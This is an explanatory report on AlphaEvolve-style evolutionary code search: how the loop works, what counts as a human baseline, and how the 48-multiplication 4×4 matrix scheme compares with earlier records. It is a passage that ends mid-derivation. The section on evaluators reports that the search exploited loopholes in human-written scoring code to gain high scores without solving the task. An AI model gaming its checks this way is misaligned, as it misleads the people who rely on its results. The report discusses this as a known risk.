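# Evolutionary code search against human-engineered algorithms and ML infrastructure: how strong the claims are

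## How evolutionary code search works and what it is compared with

Evolutionary code search improves computer programs by automated trial and selection. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, proposes changes to a program. An automatic test runs and scores each changed version, and the next round of proposals builds on the high scorers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the May 2025 post announcing the best-known system of this kind, makes three notable claims. The system found a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation,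 such as a matrix product, on an accelerator chip.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal. Anyone with a computer can check whether the 48-step procedure gives the right answer, but only Google can count its idle processors. It also helps, in judging each claim, to know what the system does on its own and what people do for it.

### One turn of the loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the white paper behind the announcement, illustrates the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The user starts with an ordinary code file and puts special comment lines, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, around the parts the system may rewrite, which in this example are the network's design and training settings. Everything outside the markers stays fixed. The marked code has to be complete enough to run, but it can be as crude as one-line functions that return a constant.

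The same file contains a function named "evaluate". This function is the evaluator, which people write to run a candidate program and return its score. For the classifier, the score is the share of images that the network labels correctly. Evaluators for mathematical problems are often even simpler. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

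A turn begins at the program database, which stores earlier programs with their scores. The controlling software draws one parent program from it, plus a few others as inspiration. In the white paper's example, the parent labels 86.2% of images correctly and an older program labels 79.6% correctly. The software then assembles a prompt that contains an instruction to act as an expert developer, the older program and the parent with their scores, and the format for proposing a change. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also have the language model draft part of the instructions, and it evolves those drafts in a separate database.

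The language model replies with an edit, written as pairs of passages. Each pair contains a passage copied exactly from the parent and the text to replace it. In the example, the model's stated reason for the edit is that three blocks of layers are too few for the task. The edit raises the number to six and swaps the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training) for a variant that discourages large weights. The software applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the resulting program. The program is judged on its performance, regardless of the stated reason, so the search can make progress even if the language model is often wrong.

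The new program then goes back to the database with its score. If the database kept only the top few programs, it would soon fill with near-copies of one idea, so AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods of keeping a population varied. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. In MAP-Elites, the software sorts programs into cells by some feature and keeps the best one in each cell. Novikov and colleagues say little more than that their algorithm was inspired by both. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on speeding up computation with encrypted data on Google's chips, gives program length and code complexity as examples of features used for sorting. It adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database.

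For exact rules one has to turn to an open system. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, publish theirs. When their system refines good programs, it picks program S as the parent with probability

Pr(S) = (1 / rank of S) / (sum of 1 / rank over the whole population).

The best program is ten times as likely to become a parent as the tenth best. When the system explores, it picks parents at random, regardless of rank.

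### Cheap tests first, and two kinds of model

Scoring one candidate can take seconds or require training a neural network, so AlphaEvolve lets the user split the evaluation into stages. A new program starts with a small test that catches broken code, and it moves on to each harder test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. This rejects most bad candidates with little computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, on scoring a single candidate. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to write down as code, such as simplicity, though such a score no longer depends only on running the program.

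In the 2025 work, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals, and the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls and beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than mixed runs. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this is because a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but more varied.

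How to read the results also depends on whether the evolved program is itself the answer or a program that searches for the answer. Georgiev and colleagues call the second approach the search mode and used it for most of their problems. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow, expensive call to a language model then starts a cheap search through millions of possibilities. Similarly, AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical search program that found the 48-multiplication procedure.

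### What people supply

Google has sold access to AlphaEvolve since a private preview in December 2025. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, the customer must provide a starting program, with the open parts marked, and an evaluator, which runs on the customer's own machines. The customer also supplies background knowledge about the problem. The service proposes candidate programs and sends them to the customer, whose evaluator scores them. The scores then go back to the service, which also handles selection and storage. The customer alone decides what counts as a better program.

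The evaluator is code that people write, and it can have flaws, although Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, call it the "ground truth". Georgiev and colleagues found that the search would exploit loopholes in their evaluators. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at selected points, a function that dips below zero between those points gets full marks. Getting a high score through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the task better, is called evaluator exploitation, and it is a risk for every result of this kind. The evaluator also has to reward partial progress. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked faster and better than the more obvious count of touching cylinders, because it shows how close an arrangement is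 to a solution.

Reports differ on how much human work evolutionary code search takes. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took no more than a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered the system towards valid solutions. Both can be true, since it probably takes hours to get a first run and, on some problems, months to learn what to ask for.

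The quality of the advice matters too. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when a subject expert used it than when another user did. Even a small hint can be enough, as one of their experiments shows. They were looking for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry of q² points, where q was the square of a prime. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then added to the prompt that leaving out q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. The next run immediately reached that order and eventually matched the known result, though nobody could give such a hint with confidence on an open problem.

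So "the system discovered it" usually describes a joint effort. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, who sensibly says that engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release, while the search space shrinks. The method also doesn't work for tasks that have no automatic evaluator, as in much laboratory science, because the loop has nothing to select on. Novikov and colleagues name this as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

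### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its open relatives

The loop is older than AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves a single function inside a fixed program. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. People wrote a simple program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities. This produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, compared with 496 for the previous best.

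AlphaEvolve keeps this design and enlarges nearly every part of it. The figures below come from Google DeepMind's own comparison of its two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under evolution | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Scoring one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
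| Language model | small; larger ones brought no benefit | the strongest available, with a benefit |

The rows on samples and scoring time are related because a search that needs fewer samples can spend more computing time on each one. If each evaluation takes 100 hours of computing, a million samples would need 100 million hours. A few thousand samples would need a few hundred thousand hours, which is still enormous but within reach of a company like Google. Better proposals reduce the number of samples needed, which makes slow evaluators practical, and many engineering problems have slow evaluators. Novikov and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes, and found that each part they tested helped.

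Any Google Cloud customer has been able to run AlphaEvolve since July 2026, but its code remains closed. Other groups have built open systems on the same pattern: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, DeepEvolve, ThetaEvolve and the CodeEvolve of Assumpção and colleagues. The closed code limits how well these groups can compare their systems with AlphaEvolve. Assumpção and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve themselves with equal budgets, but for AlphaEvolve they had to use Google's reported scores, without knowing how many attempts or how much computing produced them.

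### What it means to beat people

A claim that a program outdoes human work needs a human baseline, the human-made result that the system is said to beat. In this field, the term "human baseline" refers to four quite different things.

One baseline is the published record, meaning the best known result for a precisely stated problem at a given date. In 11 dimensions, for example, the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known result on about 75% of them and improving it on about 20%. How much it means to beat a record depends on how hard people had already tried, since some records have withstood decades of attempts while others have stood because few people cared. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts using traditional methods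 could probably have matched some of the improvements, and that later work had already improved on some of the results announced in May 2025.

Another baseline is code in production, such as the scheduling rule that Google's data centres used before AlphaEvolve's. Real systems depend on such code, so improving on it has practical value, but it is harder to say how good the old code was. Its quality seems to vary in the customer reports that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius collect. The quantum computing company qBraid says that AlphaEvolve improved on a family of error-correcting codes that its staff had spent years refining, which sounds difficult. Another customer, Pebble, reports a 56% cut in the relative error of a performance model. That model had applied one fixed correction factor, 0.8, to every workload, so improving on it does not sound difficult.

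A specialist's hand-tuned rule is a separate kind of baseline, though such rules often run in production too. They are usually heuristics, which give good decisions quickly but don't guarantee the best one. The main case here is the training kernel, where AlphaEvolve wrote a better heuristic than an engineer's for cutting large matrix products into blocks. Because a heuristic trades quality for speed, it is expected to fall short of the best possible result. Beating it shows that some of that gap could be closed, but it remains unknown how close the specialist could have come with another month of work.

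The last kind of baseline is people working under a time limit, on the same task and with the same evaluator as the machine. It is the only one of the four that directly measures how well people do the task. The others use finished work, which took an unknown number of hours and often had other goals, such as code that colleagues can maintain. None of the three headline claims of May 2025 rests on a timed trial, which makes it much harder to infer "as good as the engineers" from "better than the existing code".

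Later announcements are often vaguer about the baseline. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update one year on, credits the system with warehouse routes 10.4% more efficient than "previous heavily optimized solutions" at the company FM Logistic. The earlier solutions may have been heavily optimised, but a reader can't tell from that description alone.

Three questions therefore apply to every result: what did it beat, who can check it, and does it hold on new cases? The third hardly arises for a matrix procedure, which is either correct for all matrices or wrong. It is crucial for a heuristic, because a search that makes thousands of attempts against the same test cases can produce a rule that works on those cases but few others. The remedy is held-out data, which is kept out of the search and used only to test its final result.

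FunSearch's work on bin packing is reasonably strong on all three questions. The task is to put items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared their evolved rule with two textbook heuristics: first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. This baseline is modest but well defined. They evolved the rule on generated cases, then tested it on four public benchmark sets, three of which contain larger problems than any in the search. Best fit used between 4.9% and 6.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The evolved rule used 5.3% more on the set with the smallest problems, slightly better than best fit, and 2.5% more on the set with the largest. The paper also prints an example of the evolved code, about ten lines long, so readers can rerun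 that rule in an afternoon. Google's engineers also tested their scheduling and kernel heuristics on held-out data, but the workloads, the old code and the measurements are all internal to the company.

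## Matrix multiplication: results that anyone can check exactly

Each of AlphaEvolve's matrix results is a list of numbers, a few thousand in the best-known case, and anyone can use school algebra to check whether the list gives a correct method for multiplying matrices. This check doesn't show whether the method is faster, although Novikov and colleagues present the results under the heading of faster matrix multiplication.

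### Why multiplications matter more than additions

The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. The top left entry of the result is a11·b11 + a12·b21, where a12 is the entry of A in row 1 and column 2, and so on. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method uses eight in all. For n×n matrices it uses n³, so 4×4 matrices need 64.

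Matrix multiplication rules are compared by counting only their multiplications because the entries can themselves be matrices, which take far longer to multiply than to add, even though a computer takes about as long to add two numbers as to multiply them. If a 4,000×4,000 matrix is cut into 16 blocks of 1,000×1,000, a suitable rule for 4×4 matrices works on the blocks as if they were single numbers. Adding two blocks takes a million operations, while multiplying them by the textbook method takes nearly two billion. A rule that saves one block multiplication therefore uses fewer operations overall, even if it needs hundreds of extra block additions.

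The rule has to meet one condition. With numbers, x·y equals y·x, but with blocks the order matters, so every factor from A must stay on the left and every factor from B on the right. (Older schemes for 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but Novikov and colleagues point out that they don't work on blocks.)

The saving also compounds, because each block multiplication can use the same rule on smaller blocks. If a rule multiplies k×k matrices with r multiplications, using it repeatedly on large n×n matrices takes work proportional to n^(log_k r), where log_k r is the power to which k must be raised to give r. For the textbook method, this exponent is 3.

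### Strassen's seven products

Strassen showed in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough for 2×2 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his products as follows:

- p1 = a11 · (b12 − b22)
- p2 = (a11 + a12) · b22
- p3 = (a21 + a22) · b11
- p4 = (a12 − a22) · (b21 + b22)
- p5 = (a11 + a22) · (b11 + b22)
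- p6 = a22 · (b21 − b11)
- p7 = (a21 − a11) · (b11 + b12)

Additions and subtractions of these seven numbers give the four entries of the product. Two of the entries are short:

- c12 = p1 + p2 = (a11·b12 − a11·b22) + (a11·b22 + a12·b22) = a11·b12 + a12·b22
- c21 = p3 + p6 = (a21·b11 + a22·b11) + (a22·b21 − a22·b11) = a21·b11 + a22·b21

The other two need four products each, and more terms cancel:

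- c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6 = (a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22) + (a12·b21 + a12·b22 − a22·b21 − a22·b22) − (a11·b22 + a12·b22) + (a22·b21 − a22·b11) = a11·b11 + a12·b21
- c22 = p5 + p1 − p3 + p7 = (a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22) + (a11·b12 − a11·b22) − (a21·b11 + a22·b11) + (a21·b11 + a21·b12 − a11·b11 − a11·b12) = a21·b12 + a22·b22

These are exactly the textbook entries. No step swaps a factor from A with a factor from B, so the scheme works on blocks.

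A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's scheme multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, and applying it again to each block product takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 48. This lowers the exponent from about 2.807 for Strassen's scheme to log_4 48, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts at about 2.792.

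The difference is small but grows with matrix size. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, which can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks five times in succession, the textbook method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. Strassen's scheme takes 282 million, and a 48-multiplication scheme takes 255 million, about 10% fewer than Strassen's.

### A scheme as a list of triples

Each of Strassen's products has three ingredients: a weighted sum of entries of A, a weighted sum of entries of B, and a pattern that fixes where the product goes in the output and with what sign. Mathematicians call the first two linear forms. A rank decomposition is a list of such triples (L, R, P) for which

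AB = L_1(A)·R_1(B)·P_1 + L_2(A)·R_2(B)·P_2 + … + L_r(A)·R_r(B)·P_r

holds for all matrices A and B. The number of triples, r, is the rank of the scheme, and it equals the number of multiplications. In this form, Strassen's whole scheme fits in a small table.

| Product | L: weights on a11, a12, a21, a22 | R: weights on b11, b12, b21, b22 | P: weights in c11, c12, c21, c22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
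| p2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| p3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| p4 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| p5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| p6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| p7 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

For 4×4 matrices, each triple has 3 × 16 = 48 weights, so a scheme of rank 48 consists of 2,304 numbers. Finding them is hard, and even for 3×3 matrices nobody knows the lowest possible rank.

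### The search program that AlphaEvolve evolved

AlphaEvolve evolved a program to look for those 2,304 numbers, whereas AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, searched for the numbers directly.

The starting program used gradient descent, a standard method. It filled the list with random complex numbers and measured how far the resulting scheme was from true matrix multiplication. An off-the-shelf optimiser called Adam then repeatedly adjusted every number slightly to reduce this error.

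Novikov and colleagues print the changes, made over 15 successive mutations, that led to the 48-multiplication scheme. One swaps the optimiser in the same way as in their image-classifier example. Others add random noise to the numbers, the adjustments and the target. A step named "hallucination" in the code replaces some entries with random values before the program measures the error. Another change limits the size of the entries, and this limit tightens and loosens over cycles of 2,000 steps. The program also gained penalties for large entries and for entries far from whole or half numbers, and the second penalty grows during the run. The evolved program varies thirteen settings between runs, up from two in the starting program.

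Novikov and colleagues describe these changes as highly non-trivial and several of the ideas as original, but most of the ingredients, such as noise, penalties and gradual schedules, are standard in neural network training. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find, through testing, a combination that works on this problem.

The evaluator ran each candidate program many times on a set of matrix sizes, with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random starting values) each time. It scored the program on the lowest rank reached for each size and on the share of seeds that reached it. The share of seeds is useful because rank is a coarse measure that most edits don't change. If a program's best rank stays at 49, for example, an edit that raises the success rate from one seed in a hundred to five is still progress that the search can build on.

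The evaluator rounded every entry in a scheme to the nearest integer or half-integer before judging it. Gradient descent produces decimals that are only nearly right, but a valid scheme must be exact, so the rounded version either reproduces matrix multiplication exactly or fails. People also asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt, so the penalty on other fractions was at least partly a response to that request. For some sizes they also put their own ideas into the starting program, which improved the results, but the 4×4 result came from the simple version.

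### What the search found

Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known rank in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and did worse in two. The table shows some of these results.

| Matrices multiplied | Best known rank before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
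| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |
| 4×4 by 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

The gains are small. Seven of the 14 improvements save one multiplication, five save two, and two save three. They also aren't all independent. A 4×4 by 4×8 product can be split into two 4×4 products, so the old record of 98 is 2 × 49, and any 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices lowers it to 96. The drop from 87 to 85 for the 4×4 by 4×7 product doesn't follow from the new 4×4 scheme in the same way, because combining that scheme with the known 38 multiplications for a 4×4 by 4×3 product only reaches 86.

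The two failures show some limits of the set-up. For 6×6 matrices, the problem may have been memory, since Novikov and colleagues report that runs beyond 5×5 with 1,000 seeds often ran out of memory on a single accelerator chip. For 4×4 by 4×9, the record of 104 comes from A. Smirnov, who asks in the title of a 2022 paper whether the solution is "irreducibly irrational". If it is, a search that rounds everything to multiples of one half could not have found that scheme.

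For 3×3 matrices, the record of 23 multiplications dates from 1976, and AlphaEvolve only matched it. Some work on this size now tries to reduce the number of additions instead. *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3*3 Matrix Multiplication* (Sun, 2026) gives a scheme with 56 additions and subtractions, where earlier schemes needed 60, 59 and 58.

### How a stranger checks a scheme

Two formulas made of sums and products agree for all inputs if every coefficient agrees. A rank decomposition has one coefficient to check for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the output. That coefficient is the sum, over all triples in the decomposition, of the product of the three matching weights. It must be 1 if the textbook formula for the output entry contains the product of the chosen entries of A and B, and 0 if it doesn't.

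In Strassen's table, the total for a11·b11 in c11 should be 1, because the textbook formula for c11 contains that product. Only p5 has non-zero weights in all three places, and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The total for a11·b22 should be 0, because the formula doesn't contain it. Here p2 contributes 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, p5 contributes 1 and the other rows contribute nothing, so the total is 0. A full check of a 2×2 scheme requires 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such sums. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, of which 64 must come to 1 and the rest to 0. An ordinary laptop can compute them in seconds.

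The arithmetic has to be exact, and AlphaEvolve's scheme contains the imaginary unit i, the square root of −1. The published file format for *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* shows how to handle this. This is one of a set of unsolved problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI systems. The task is to find a scheme of rank 47 or lower. A solver submits one file containing the rank r, a polynomial f, and the tables L, R and P, each with r rows of 16 entries.

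The checker uses the polynomial to handle numbers that aren't fractions. For a scheme that contains i, the solver would give f = t² + 1, written as [1, 0, 1], and t would stand for i. The number 1/2 + i/2 becomes the pair of fractions 1/2 and 1/2. To square it, the checker multiplies out to get 1/4 + t/2 + t²/4, then replaces t² with −1, which leaves t/2. The checker never rounds. Other polynomials allow other irrational numbers, so the format would also accept schemes that AlphaEvolve's rounding rules out. The format rejects decimals, so the solver must write 0.5 as 1/2.

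That strictness also has a mathematical reason. *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* defines the border rank of a multiplication problem as, roughly, the smallest number of triples that lets schemes get arbitrarily close to the right answer. It can be lower than the true rank, so a search that works in decimals may find ever better approximations with 47 triples even if no exact scheme with 47 exists.

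On 17 May 2025, one day after the date on the white paper, an outside programmer who goes by PhialsBasement set up a public code repository to check the 48-multiplication scheme. The code, *AlphaEvolveVerify* (PhialsBasement, 2025), ran the scheme on random matrices, with errors of about 10^−16, the usual size of rounding errors on a computer. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a very good approximation would pass the same test.

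Dumas and colleagues studied the scheme in exact algebra. They found that two of its triples generate all 48 through a group of symmetries, and they used those symmetries to derive an equivalent scheme without complex numbers. That version can be downloaded from a public catalogue at the University of Lille, so readers can check all 4,096 sums themselves.

### What a correct scheme leaves open

A scheme that passes the exact check correctly multiplies all matrices of its size with the stated number of multiplications, and it also works when the entries are blocks of larger matrices. Anyone can confirm this without trusting Google. The scheme's speed also depends on the number of additions. The cost formula that Dumas and colleagues give for their version implies 315 additions and scalings (multiplications by a fixed number). The comparison below uses that count for a single pair of 4×4 matrices.

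| Method | Multiplications | Additions and scalings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's scheme, applied twice | 49 | 198 | 247 |
| 48-multiplication scheme without complex numbers | 48 | 315 | 363 |

When the matrix entries are single numbers, the textbook method needs far fewer operations. When the entries are blocks, the 48-multiplication scheme saves one block multiplication compared with Strassen's but adds 117 other block operations. If the blocks are multiplied by the textbook method, the two schemes need the same amount of arithmetic at a block size of 59×59. Above that size the new scheme needs less, but saving one multiplication in 49 cuts the arithmetic by at most 2% per round, and the count ignores the time a chip spends moving data.

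AlphaEvolve's original scheme is less efficient on real matrices because it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) identifies this overhead as a limit on the practical efficiency of such schemes. PhialsBasement's implementation ran slower than Strassen's algorithm, and Novikov and colleagues report no running times for any of their matrix schemes. AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel by 23% without changing its multiplication method, so that speedup doesn't come from these schemes.

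Two schemes that are both exactly correct on paper can differ in accuracy when run, because real programs round their numbers and the rounding errors can grow at different rates. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) published another 48-multiplication variant for this reason. The exponent in its error bound is about 2.39, compared with 2.63 for an earlier 4×4 scheme.

The check also doesn't show that 48 is the lowest possible rank, because no list of triples can prove that a valid list of 47 doesn't exist. Epoch AI acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that some of its problems probably have no solution, as would be the case here if 47 is impossible. For the 4×4 problem, it thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that computing power alone might produce a scheme of rank 47 without any mathematical insight. The problem was still open in August 2026, and the changelog in Epoch AI's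 *FrontierMath* has recorded no solution since.

Claims about what is impossible need a different and slower kind of checking. In November 2026 OpenAI published a preprint claiming that no method can bring the exponent for large matrices below 2.25. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an OpenAI paper from October had already claimed methods that come arbitrarily close to 2.25, while the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the true value is 2. Sun's claim contradicts OpenAI's. OpenAI supplied a machine-checkable proof, but it covers only a narrower version of the claim, and nobody had announced an independent expert review, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Even before these papers, the best proven exponent was about 2.371, so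 AlphaEvolve's 2.792 was never a record for very large matrices. Its record is for the number of multiplications in one small case.

Checking the arithmetic can't establish that a scheme is new. The 90-multiplication scheme for 4×5 by 5×6 passes the check regardless of who found it first, and Novikov and colleagues note that concurrent work had also reached 90. To find out which records AlphaEvolve broke, one has to go through the earlier literature.

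## Matrix multiplication: which earlier records were beaten

For 4×4 matrices, the literature before AlphaEvolve contained schemes with 48, 47 and even 46 multiplications. The claim that AlphaEvolve made the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years can therefore hold only under conditions that exclude these schemes. The conditions are reasonable, but a 2024 paper seems to have reached 48 under them first.

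### Winograd's 48 and why it fails on blocks

Shmuel Winograd published his method in 1968, a year before Strassen's. Take a row (a1, a2) and a column (b1, b2), whose product is a1·b1 + a2·b2. Winograd used the identity

a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)·(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b2·b1.

This turns two multiplications into three, but a1·a2 depends only on the row and b2·b1 only on the column, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. In a 4×4 product, every row and every column splits into two such pairs. The four rows take 8 multiplications, the four columns take 8, and the 16 entries of the result take two each, for a total of 48.

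Multiplying out the brackets gives a1·a2 + a1·b1 + b2·a2 + b2·b1, and the two subtractions leave a1·b1 + b2·a2. This is correct for numbers, since b2·a2 equals a2·b2, but usually wrong for blocks. For example, let a1 and b1 be blocks of zeros, let a2 be the 2×2 block with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let b2 be the block with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The correct answer, a2·b2, has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), but Winograd's formula gives b2·a2, which has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

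So the method can be applied only once, to matrices of numbers, and not recursively to smaller blocks. For n×n matrices with n even, it takes n³/2 + n² multiplications, which is about half the textbook count, but the exponent is still 3. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it takes 538 million multiplications, nearly twice as many as Strassen's scheme.

In 1970, Abraham Waksman improved Winograd's method to 46 multiplications for number systems that allow division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later removed the need for division. For a single pair of 4×4 matrices with ordinary numbers as entries, 46 is still better than AlphaEvolve's 48. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) had already compared Winograd's 48 with the record of 49 for block schemes more than two years before AlphaEvolve appeared.

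AlphaTensor's 2022 scheme with 47 multiplications does work on blocks, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the check for ordinary numbers, each of the 4,096 sums must equal exactly 1 or 0. Modulo 2, any odd total counts as 1 and any even total as 0, so the check is much easier to satisfy. A scheme with 47 multiplications that works on blocks of ordinary numbers would solve the open problem that Epoch AI has posed.

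### What the white paper claimed, and an earlier 48

Novikov and colleagues were mostly careful about this. Their introduction describes a rank below 49 as an open problem for 56 years "over any field with characteristic 0". These are fields in which repeatedly adding 1 never gives 0, such as the fractions, the real numbers and the complex numbers. That condition excludes AlphaTensor's 47. The word "rank" excludes Winograd's and Waksman's schemes, because rank counts multiplications only in schemes that work on blocks. They acknowledge these older schemes in a footnote.

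Later accounts of the result often omit its conditions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls the result a "historical breakthrough" and credits AlphaEvolve with the first rank-48 scheme for the real numbers as well as the complex ones. But AlphaEvolve's scheme contains the imaginary unit i, and other people found the real version.

The careful wording has a problem too, because it presents AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a rank-48 scheme for complex matrices. Igor Kaporin had announced one six months earlier, in November 2024, in the journal *Computational Mathematics and Mathematical Physics*. He used nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique, on the Brent equations, which are the same 4,096 sums that the exact check computes. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) credit him with a "previous similar result" in a footnote to the July 2026 revision of *A non-commutative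 algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*.

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme has an equivalent that uses only rational numbers, whereas *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* proves that Kaporin's has no equivalent even in the real numbers. AlphaEvolve therefore did not simply rediscover Kaporin's scheme. Its result is a real advance on Strassen, though narrower and less dramatic than the headline claim.

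| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | no | entries whose order doesn't matter |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | yes | everywhere |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | no | as Winograd, with division by 2 |
| Rosowski | 46 | no | as Winograd |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | yes | arithmetic modulo 2 |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | yes | complex numbers |
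| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | yes | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | yes | wherever division by 2 is possible |

### Davis's objection about complex numbers

Ernest Davis's *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (June 2025) questions the value of the new 48-multiplication scheme. Most matrices in practical computing contain real numbers, but AlphaEvolve's scheme introduces complex ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For a + b·i and c + d·i, these are a·c, b·d and (a + b)·(c + d). The real part of the answer is a·c − b·d, and the imaginary part is the third product minus the other two. Multiplying real matrices would then take between 50 real multiplications, if only one of the 48 products is complex, and 144, if all of them are.

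Davis notes that he is no expert on the problem, but the objection was good. It applies only to real matrices, because each of Strassen's products also requires three real multiplications when the matrices are complex. He thought AlphaEvolve's scheme might be worthwhile for long series of high-precision multiplications of complex matrices, but that such cases are probably rare.

The answer came within weeks, when Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers from the scheme. Their method rests on a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

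A·B = U⁻¹ · (U·A·V⁻¹) · (V·B·W⁻¹) · W.

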